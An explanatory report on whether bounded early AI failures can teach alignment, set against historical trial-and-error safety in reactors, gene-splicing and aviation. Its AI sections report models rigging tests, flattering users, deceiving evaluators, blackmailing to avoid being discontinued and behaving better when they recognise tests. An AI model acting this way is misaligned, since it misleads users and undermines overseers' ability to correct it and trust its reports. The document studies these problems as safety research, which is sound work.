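# Early AI Failures of Limited Damage as a Way to Learn Safety

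## Why might early AI failures make later AI systems safe?

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or follows tendencies, that its developers and users did not intend. It can happen because developers shape a modern language model's behaviour through training rather than writing it out line by line. They train the model on enormous amounts of text, then reward it for answers and actions that people or automatic graders approve of, and what it learns may differ from what they wanted. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests can learn to rig them, and a model rewarded for pleasing users can learn to flatter them. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, listed both behaviours among the faults of that year's systems and noted that the flattery had become so bad that developers withdrew models.

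Episodes like that cost money, damage trust and can hurt individual users, but they are bounded failures, meaning that society can survive the total harm and recover from it. A catastrophe is harm from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or the permanent loss of control over its future. In this report, an AI system is weak if it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and strong if it could. These labels do not measure intelligence itself, so a system that writes superb software still counts as weak if it could not cause a catastrophe.

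Some people who take misalignment seriously are still fairly optimistic because weak AI systems come before strong ones. They expect misalignment to show up first in systems that cannot do irreparable damage, and they think people will notice it, work out what went wrong and fix it before the stakes rise. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an early version of this argument in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He expected AI systems to fail in ways that fall short of extinction before they failed in ways that cause it, and he expected researchers to learn from those failures instead of hacking around them and redeploying. This was his main reason for thinking that advanced AI would probably not wipe out humanity by working against it. His extremely rough guess was that humanity had about a 90 percent chance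 of avoiding that outcome, even with no extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future.

### The links in the argument

Shah's short statement packs in several claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true. Taken apart, the argument runs:

1. Weak misaligned systems fail before strong ones exist.
2. The harm from those failures is bounded.
3. Society recovers from it.
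4. People can read the cause from the failure.
5. The repair transfers, meaning that it still holds for strong systems.

The argument needs all five claims. If everyone misreads a harmless failure, nobody learns anything useful from it, and even a perfect diagnosis of a weak system's fault helps little if strong systems fail for other reasons. Optimists tend to rely heavily on one or two of these claims and mostly assume the rest, so two optimists can agree on the conclusion but have different claims to defend.

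### Failing early enough to matter

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bases its case mainly on the order in which AI systems are developed. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump from toy problems to a world-changing machine. On that view, early systems are useful only for practice, and OpenAI acted on it when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". OpenAI therefore follows a policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing models step by step and studying what happens in real use.

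*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose lead author is the same Rohin Shah, states the premise more exactly. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities do not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. Some surprises are tolerable if they are rare enough to deal with, each stays within a narrow skill, and a model does not go from helpless to reliable in one step. If progress is continuous in this sense, developers can test their safety methods as they go and catch a false assumption when it first starts to matter.

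The evidence for this is decent but not overwhelming. Shah and colleagues searched the literature on sudden gains and found only a few cases in which a model's performance on a task jumped from chance level to above 90 percent. The two they describe each involved about a tenfold increase in training computation, or more. For broad collections of tests, they cite work that forecast scores across a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is good enough to rule out a leap from chatbot to superhuman machine, but some harmful surprises are still possible.

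This kind of continuity also doesn't guarantee enough time to learn from early failures. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems doing AI research will set off a runaway loop, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice a problem and react. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the same worry. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.) In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike wrote that AI research had begun to automate itself and that there might not be much time left to work out how to align superhuman systems. So weak systems could fail first, as the optimist predicts, and there could still be too little time to diagnose and fix the problem before stronger systems arrive.

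### Keeping the harm small

Optimists spend the least effort on showing that society will survive the early failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had recently left a job in AI safety, makes the claim most boldly when he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, because new models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a very smooth trend. This is a sensible argument against one model abruptly overpowering the world, but it does not show that society can absorb every lesser failure.

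The large developers are more cautious. Shah and colleagues warn that nobody can wait for severe harms to occur in the real world before deciding how to prevent them. OpenAI expects that some future models may be too risky to release in the ordinary way, so developers would have to limit the harm deliberately. It suggests testing these models in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself.

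Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay by the company's researcher Sam Bowman, sets out the most thorough proposal, though Bowman gives its opinions as his own. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The essay is about early AGI, at about the level of a human expert in at least some important fields. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to get such a system right by design, so he proposes a loop of testing and correction. Developers train the model with today's imperfect methods and audit it at several points with many largely independent tests. Some tests inspect the model's internal workings, and others are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. When a test turns up a warning sign, the developers look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change something and try again. They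 repeat this until the tests turn up no more warning signs, and they keep monitoring the model after release in case the audits missed something.

Most of the failures in Bowman's plan happen in the laboratory, before the model has affected anything important. The plan therefore relies less than Garriga-Alonso's on society managing to recover from failures, but it depends almost entirely on detecting misalignment and finding its cause.

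### Reading the failure correctly

In 2019, Shah said he could not really picture AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and that he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a system deceiving people in some earlier, survivable case. His interviewers asked whether researchers might mistake deliberate concealment for an ordinary malfunction. Shah doubted it, but admitted he had no particular argument against it.

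Leike reports that OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed the highest rates recorded until then, though Anthropic trained most of the deception away before release. Several models of that generation would also blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic added some training examples and practice scenarios, and the measured rate of such behaviour fell to roughly zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onwards. Optimists can cite this as a case in which developers found a failure in real systems and corrected it with little effort.

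How much this proves depends on how misalignment is measured. In Anthropic's audits, one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in another, and a third judges the result. Leike calls this the best alignment metric available, but very imperfect. One weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed data that made the model more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike takes this as a sign that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. This is reassuring about that model, but Leike does not vouch for other companies' systems.

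Researchers may respond to an early failure by covering the symptom instead of repairing the cause. In 2019, Shah gave the example of fairness. People noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, and a great deal of research followed while the systems stayed in use. This shows that researchers responded to a visible fault, but not that they removed it. In Bowman's example, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks, and the cheating decreased after Anthropic adjusted the training. But the released model still took related shortcuts, which could make it frustrating to program with.

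Bowman also points out that the loop can make its own tests less reliable. Suppose developers audit a model, retrain it and audit it again until it passes. The model that passes may be aligned, or it may just be the first one whose faults the audits can't detect, since every round selects slightly for faults that escape the tests. With a large and varied set of excellent tests, Bowman thinks developers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without doing much harm. With only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to let a dangerous model through.

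### Whether the repair carries over

In an essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need a system to behave well even when misbehaviour would be catastrophic, but they can safely test it only in situations where misbehaviour would be survivable. Testing it in the more dangerous situations would itself carry a real risk of catastrophe.

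People do use low-stakes experience to judge high-stakes situations. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not kill him, though the friend has never had the chance to. The moon landing succeeded on the first attempt that counted. In 2024, Carlsmith attributed this to engineers working first in low-stakes settings similar enough to the high-stakes one, until they had learned enough to be confident. This version of the optimist argument centres on transferring lessons from one setting to the other, so it depends mostly on the two being similar enough.

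He sees several reasons why the practice setting might not be similar enough for AI. Developers may be unable to tell whether a long and complicated piece of work was honest, even when nothing is at stake. The system may be trying to mislead them. And as systems improve, developers need more practice but can run fewer safe tests. For example, a system that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run on any computer with ordinary security.

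Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that the foreseeable ways of building AI don't require lessons to carry over across one drastic jump from low intelligence to high. Developers will keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so each lesson only has to hold for slightly more intelligent systems. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes a related point in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He doubts that experience with AI so far fits the idea of a single threshold beyond which it is too late to recover. One reply to Barak's essay argues that moving continuously from failures people can learn from to failures that kill them "does not change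 the need to generalize across them". Barak and this reply can both be right, since small steps make each generalisation easier to trust but one of those steps will still be irreversible.

The optimists also see limits to what early failures can teach. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Bowman expects his method to weaken once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning, because the repairs may stop working and the systems may get past the tests in ways no human tester would have thought of. Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment was still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced.

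They hope the lessons will apply far enough to produce AI systems that people can trust to do alignment research, and that those systems will then take over the work. Shah had roughly the same plan in 2019, which was to deal first with systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as humans and then ask them to help with whatever comes next. This claim is more modest than saying that a repair to a chatbot will hold for a superintelligence, and much easier to defend. But it requires each generation of AI to be trustworthy enough to work on the next.

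### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky objects that people will get no second attempt at aligning the first strong AI system. Christiano agrees, but thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot by studying small-scale models of alignment failures, trying to meet standards for understanding a system's internals that they cannot yet meet, and working on open theoretical questions. Nearly all of this is laboratory work, so his argument hardly depends on society recovering from AI failures. It does depend on researchers being able to identify what caused a failure and apply the lessons to later systems.

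He does not promise that people will learn enough. In the same essay, he expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they will not have to face the problem until it is too late. They also will not be able to tell clearly from experience which of their analogies between present and future systems are right. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

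The repairs of 2025 already show that we can learn something from early failures, but whether we will learn enough depends on how fast the danger grows in the meantime. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

A small calculation with invented numbers gives a feel for the gap. Take a single cause of misalignment.

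- *p* is the chance that it leads to catastrophe if nobody learns anything.
- *q* is the chance that it first shows itself in a survivable form.
- *d* is the chance that, having seen it, people read it correctly.
- *r* is the chance that, having read it correctly, they make a repair that transfers to strong systems.

Learning removes the danger only if all three steps succeed, which happens with probability *q* × *d* × *r*. The remaining risk is therefore

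*p*(1 − *qdr*).

If *p* = 0.30, *q* = 0.8, *d* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.7, then *qdr* is about 0.39 and the remaining risk is about 0.18. About 60 percent of the original risk remains, even though each step was more likely to succeed than to fail. To cut the risk tenfold, to 0.03, *qdr* has to reach 0.9. If the three factors are equal, each has to be about 0.965.

The starting value of 0.30 is illustrative, and people's actual estimates of the total risk change a lot. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January 2026. But learning removes the same share of the risk, *qdr*, whatever *p* is, and that share can't exceed the smallest of the three factors. If *q* stays at 0.8, even perfect diagnosis and repair only reduce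 a risk of 0.30 to 0.06, because one time in five the cause gives no survivable warning.

An optimist like Garriga-Alonso would object that people get more than one chance, and extra chances do help up to a point. Suppose that any cause that produces a survivable failure produces three, and that each time researchers have an independent 0.49 chance (0.7 × 0.7) of reading the failure correctly and making a lasting repair. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.51³, or about 0.87, and the remaining risk falls to about 0.09, half of what a single chance leaves. This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent, though. If researchers misread a failure because it looks like a harmless bug, they will probably misread it again the next time. And if Bowman is right about selection, *d* can fall from one round to the next, as developers train away the faults their tests detect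 and leave the rest.

The formula also favors the optimistic case in other ways. It leaves out the harm from the early failures themselves, and the harm from a wrong diagnosis that makes people more confident than before. It also assumes that the early failure was survivable. If a supposedly small failure could turn into the catastrophe, the probability of that has to be added to the total, and diagnosis afterwards cannot reduce it.

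## When can a dangerous technology be made safe by trial and error?

The optimistic argument about AI is a recent version of an older one. Since the 1940s, philosophers and social scientists have disagreed about when a society can deal with a hazard by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. They were writing about social reform, pesticides and nuclear reactors, and together they worked out fairly precisely the conditions this method requires.

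### Small steps and cheap corrections

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, called his version piecemeal social engineering. He defended it against planners who wanted to redesign a whole society at once, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism*. He began writing both books in response to fascism and the Second World War, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Popper's engineer makes small adjustments and goes "step by step, carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", in a passage that Econlib quotes. A small mistake does less damage than a large one and is easier to trace. If unemployment rises after a government changes one tax, the government can suspect that tax, but if it changed everything at once, it would have no particular change to suspect.

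Technologies make this harder because they start small and then grow. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he reasoned that nobody knows enough about a technology's harms early on to regulate it well, because many of the harms appear only after people have deployed it widely and built other things around it. Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016) quotes his own summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

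Collingridge wanted decision-makers to admit their ignorance and prefer options they could reverse or correct once problems appeared, rather than expect better forecasting to solve this. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that keeping the ability to correct mistakes is itself expensive, since someone has to pay for the monitoring, the errors and the time needed to fix them. For instance, a hospital that wants to be able to drop a diagnostic program has to keep employing people who can work without it.

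### Why avoiding every error can make people less safe

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, defended trial and error in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident (Wildavsky, 1979). He attacked the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. Under that rule, he argued, people could do nothing new, and could never have built the steam engine, because they can't know in advance how a new thing will turn out. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults in the early ones.

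In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky framed this as a choice between two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book. He thought modern societies spent too much on anticipation. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so many precautions guard against things that never happen and use up money that is needed when something unexpected does. Expensive precautions also drive out small competitors. The large organisations that remain tend to respond in the same way, so a surprise can catch them all at once.

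He argued that wealth also helps, because rich societies have more resources to recover with. He compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, Nicaragua, which killed far more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wealth, because Los Angeles also had building codes written with earthquakes in mind, which are a form of anticipation.

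Wildavsky did not extend his argument to every danger. In the 1979 letter, he accepted that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. He wanted societies to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and handle the rest as they came. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted a variety of sources to fall back on. The same reasoning counts against running an economy on two or three AI models. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. They wrote that people in that situation would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky also agrees in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

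Even the boldest defender of trial and error didn't defend it for errors that end everything. He mostly objected to how easily people claim this exception. Anyone can say that a new chemical might cause a disaster, and if that is enough to forbid a trial, nobody will try anything. He also distrusted the advice to "be conservative". He argued that a risk assessment already accounts for how terrible each outcome would be, so an extra margin of caution has no clear justification.

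### Errors that leave nobody to learn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thinks trial and error cannot make us safe from some of the most important dangers of the century. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. His examples include a badly programmed superintelligence. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and car crashes because these happened many times. With an existential risk, they would have "no opportunity to learn from errors", so Bostrom wants them to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

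He softens this in a footnote, noting that smaller meteors have hit the Earth and that those impacts help people estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy our species. He thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Optimists about AI can reply that weak systems will supply the precedents. Small meteors are informative because large ones obey the same physics, and the optimists' reply works only if something similar is true of AI systems.

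A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies criticises Bostrom for treating risk only as a threat and never as an opportunity. It also argues that a disaster that kills a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. That may well be right, and the survivors could then learn from the disaster, but so many deaths seem too great a loss to accept as part of trial and error.

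The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled one, each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow concluded, as *Carrying the Fire* summarizes him, that serious accidents in systems with both features are structurally inevitable. Operators of such a plant cannot make sure their mistakes stay small, because a stuck valve and a misread dial may combine into a disaster. *The Rise of Resilience* (Boin, Comfort and Demchak, 2010) describes the same problem in whole societies. The internet needs the electricity grid, and operators control the grid over the internet, so a glitch in one can grow as it spreads to the other.

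### Making the errors affordable first

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied what regulators had done about risky technologies. They wanted to explain why no civilian technology had caused a catastrophe in the United States, even though pesticides, reactors and gene-splicing had all alarmed people. (By catastrophe they meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths a year, a much lower bar than extinction.) They had assumed that the government had handled these technologies badly, and were surprised by how sensible its methods were.

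According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well when the effects of an error are mild enough to bear and understandable feedback arrives fairly quickly. When one of these conditions is missing, they recommend creating it. This means protecting against the worst consequences first if errors could be disastrous, running controlled pilot programmes if causes are hard to separate, and trying several approaches at once if results take too long, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. They think it is a mistake to give in to the temptation to abandon trial and error and analyse everything in advance, because that analysis needs exactly the information that people lack.

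Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s, many scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned six classes of experiment. For the more dangerous of the remaining experiments, it required physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used a strain called *E. coli* K-12.

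Researchers then tested these fears. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 organisms, and all the bacteria died within a few days. In another experiment, researchers tried to make the bacteria dangerous by inserting a virus's DNA, then gave them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, at a much lower rate than the virus itself would have. The NIH relaxed its rules as such results came in, and by spring 1982 it no longer had a category of prohibited experiments.

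Some critics were less reassured. They pointed out that the one illness had taken a route that was impossible without gene-splicing, and that the rules would have restricted the same scientists who called the work safe.

Bowman's plan for AI takes much the same approach of containing the system, provoking failures and adjusting. But an AI system, unlike K-12, might recognise a test and behave better because of it.

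Nuclear power was much harder to make safe by trial and error. As reactors grew larger in the mid-1960s, engineers could no longer guarantee that the surrounding building would contain the effects of a melted core, so safety came to depend on preventing serious accidents. Regulators couldn't easily check how well prevention was working. They later proposed a safety goal that required deadly accidents to be so rare that a hundred reactors would have to run for hundreds of years to show that they met it. Even a deliberate meltdown in a remote place would have tested only one of the many courses a meltdown can take.

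These authors' requirements add up to five conditions. Judging by Morone and Woodhouse's histories, the three technologies meet them to very different degrees.

| Condition | Pesticides | Recombinant DNA research | Large nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials are small | No: farmers sprayed whole regions | Yes: laboratory experiments | No: each trial is a full-sized plant |
| Feedback is quick | No: about 25 years for persuasive evidence against DDT | Mostly: days to a couple of years | For minor faults only |
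| People can trace causes | Often for bees and crops, rarely for human cancers | Yes, in controlled experiments | Partly: designs differ, and reports of faults pile up |
| Errors are affordable | Mostly, though wildlife and workers suffered | Yes, given containment | Not if a core melts and containment fails |
| People can change course | Yes, slowly | Yes: the NIH tightened or relaxed its rules | Only through costly refits |

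Pesticides fail two of these conditions badly, and trial and error still worked better than Morone and Woodhouse had expected. Farmers and regulators eventually moved to less persistent chemicals. Slow or confusing feedback delays learning but doesn't prevent it, so long as the damage stays bearable in the meantime. Keeping the damage bearable therefore matters more than the other four conditions, and these writers also disagree about it most. Wildavsky would usually let a trial go ahead and deal with the consequences, while Morone and Woodhouse want protection in place first. For the risks Bostrom describes, neither approach works unless the protection is certain to hold.

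The American record doesn't settle whether trial and error can make a dangerous technology safe. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the country may have been lucky, or that some harm may not have appeared yet. They also wrote that the greenhouse effect posed no threat of actual harm for at least half a century. The harm came sooner, and by then the world economy depended so heavily on fossil fuels that change was expensive, difficult and slow, as Collingridge had warned.

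### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a technology like electricity or the internet.

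Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on AI transforming the economy slowly and on people staying in control of it. They expect the transformation to take decades, however fast researchers improve the underlying methods, because companies have to turn the methods into products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned whole factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further where errors could do serious harm. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, could expand each round of testing only so far beyond the last, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually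 conceive of it, an incoherent idea.

If they are right, AI meets the five conditions fairly well. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction program from the health software company Epic, which missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it could partly rely on doctors' existing suspicions. The failure was serious and the setting dangerous, but people could trace it to a particular mistake. Similarly, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic trading halts.

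Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about speed looks weaker now than when they wrote. They cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, and they said its effect on real software engineering seemed modest. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The AI industry is unusually receptive to the technology, and hospitals may still take decades to adopt it, but the AI industry also builds the next AI systems.

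Researchers disagree about where the danger from AI would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they regard the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant. Shah and colleagues and Leike worry about a runaway loop of automated AI research, which could run inside a few companies without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures or for regulators to approve a product. If the loop produced a system that people couldn't control, resilience would not be much help. Boin and colleagues describe resilience as a society's capacity to absorb a disaster and emerge with its core institutions intact, which assumes that the society survives.

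Narayanan and Kapoor present their picture as the median outcome and do not try to assign it probabilities. Someone could accept that median and still want to prevent the worst case, just as Wildavsky wanted to prevent the most dangerous evils.

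## What do aviation and medicine show about learning from accidents?

Commercial aviation is the usual example of a dangerous technology that people made safe by learning from its failures. According to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than five a decade later. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, reports in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* that airlines had four fatal accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures.

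A single year with only four accidents is a poor guide. The rate fell from 0.27 in 2024 to a lower figure in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, largely because one crash killed 260 people. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, uses different definitions and counts eight fatal accidents in 2025. Its five-year averages are steadier. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. By that measure, the rate is now roughly two hundred times lower than in 1959, though the comparison is inexact because the organisations count accidents differently.

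Aviation learned from hundreds of accidents that killed many people, though none came close to threatening society as a whole. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents and more than 30,000 deaths on board since 1959, over almost a billion departures. Some of the improvement in safety also has little to do with studying crashes. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes part of it to the new technology introduced with each generation of aircraft.

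### How a crash leads to a repair

Airliners carry flight recorders that can survive a crash. The recorders store cockpit sounds and measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, so investigators can reconstruct the last minutes of a flight even if everyone on board died.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates the industry. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them. When the FAA finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of that type to inspect, repair or change something. Aircraft of one type are nearly identical, so one crash can lead to repairs on thousands of planes.

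Keeping the investigator separate from the regulator is useful because the regulator may have helped cause the accident. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter was flying above the maximum altitude for its route, and an agency investigating itself might have ended its inquiry with that finding. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* instead lists the failures of the regulator, the FAA, first in the probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on warnings about it.

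The aviation industry also learns from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

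The FAA responded by paying for a reporting system and asking NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone can submit a report, and NASA's analysts remove details that would identify the sender and alert the responsible organisations if they see a hazard. A pilot who broke a rule can get limited immunity from penalties by reporting it within ten days, under certain conditions. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents this prevented.

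But reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. The 2025 collision happened where an airliner and a helicopter had nearly collided in 2013. A working group set up after that near miss recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, and the FAA did neither, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). Investigators later found thousands of earlier cases in which airliners and helicopters had come too close near the airport. The FAA closed that stretch of the route only after the fatal 2025 collision.

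Other countries' investigations are often incomplete too. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations, and 19 percent in Africa.

### The Comet

Engineers still study the failures of the British de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner. It entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm shortly after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court of inquiry blamed either the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it.

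On 10 January 1954, another Comet broke up in clear air near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland modified everything anyone had thought of as a possible cause, including the engines, the controls and the wings. Nobody considered that the fuselage might have failed from metal fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated stress produces. The Comets returned to service on 23 March, before anyone knew what had caused the crash. On 8 April, a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. This time the authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

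Investigators then tried to reproduce the failure. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, sank a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and out again to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the evidence apart as air would have. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights. After 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, it split at the corner of a squarish hatch window.

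Guided by that result, the investigators used a scale model to work out where the pieces of the Elba aircraft should have fallen. Within hours of searching the new area, they recovered a section of the roof with two squarish windows for a navigation aerial. The metal had clear marks of fatigue, and the break had started in that section.

Investigators still had to explain why de Havilland had missed the problem. The company had tested its cabin well beyond the legal requirements. A test section had lasted 16,000 pressure cycles before it failed, and a Comet was expected to make only 10,000 flights. But the company had earlier tested the strength of the same section at twice the normal pressure, which permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it much more resistant to fatigue. The cabins of Comets in passenger service had never been put under double pressure, and they lasted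 only about 1,000 flights, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) says that experts generally shared the company's belief that a cabin which survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue.

In July 1956, a new British rule required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Other companies designed their jets so that a crack would not destroy the aircraft, and a redesigned Comet returned to airline service in 1958.

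The inquiry succeeded, but only after 99 deaths and at least one wrong repair. The people who modified the Comet after the Elba crash were competent and had every reason to get it right, but they guessed at a cause and resumed flights, and 21 people died as a result. The inquiry also left some doubts. The Naples wreck was too deep to recover, so the court could give no positive answer about that crash, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955), and the official cause of the Calcutta crash is still the storm.

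### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators understood the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX within weeks of its first crash, but a second plane still crashed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its recorders showed that software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was supposed to make the aircraft handle like older 737s in certain steep manoeuvres. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and was wrong by about 21 degrees on this aircraft. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know what was pushing the nose down.

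The same thing had happened to another crew on the same aircraft the day before, but they cut the electric power to the stabiliser (the movable surface on the tail that MCAS controlled) and landed safely. Their log entry about this near miss left out the most important details, according to Indonesia's accident investigators, and the next crew took off with the fault still in the aircraft.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of failure to their flight manuals, but it did not ground the aircraft. In early December, its engineers used a standard method to estimate that, if nobody corrected the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The estimate became public only a year later, at a hearing of the US House transportation committee.

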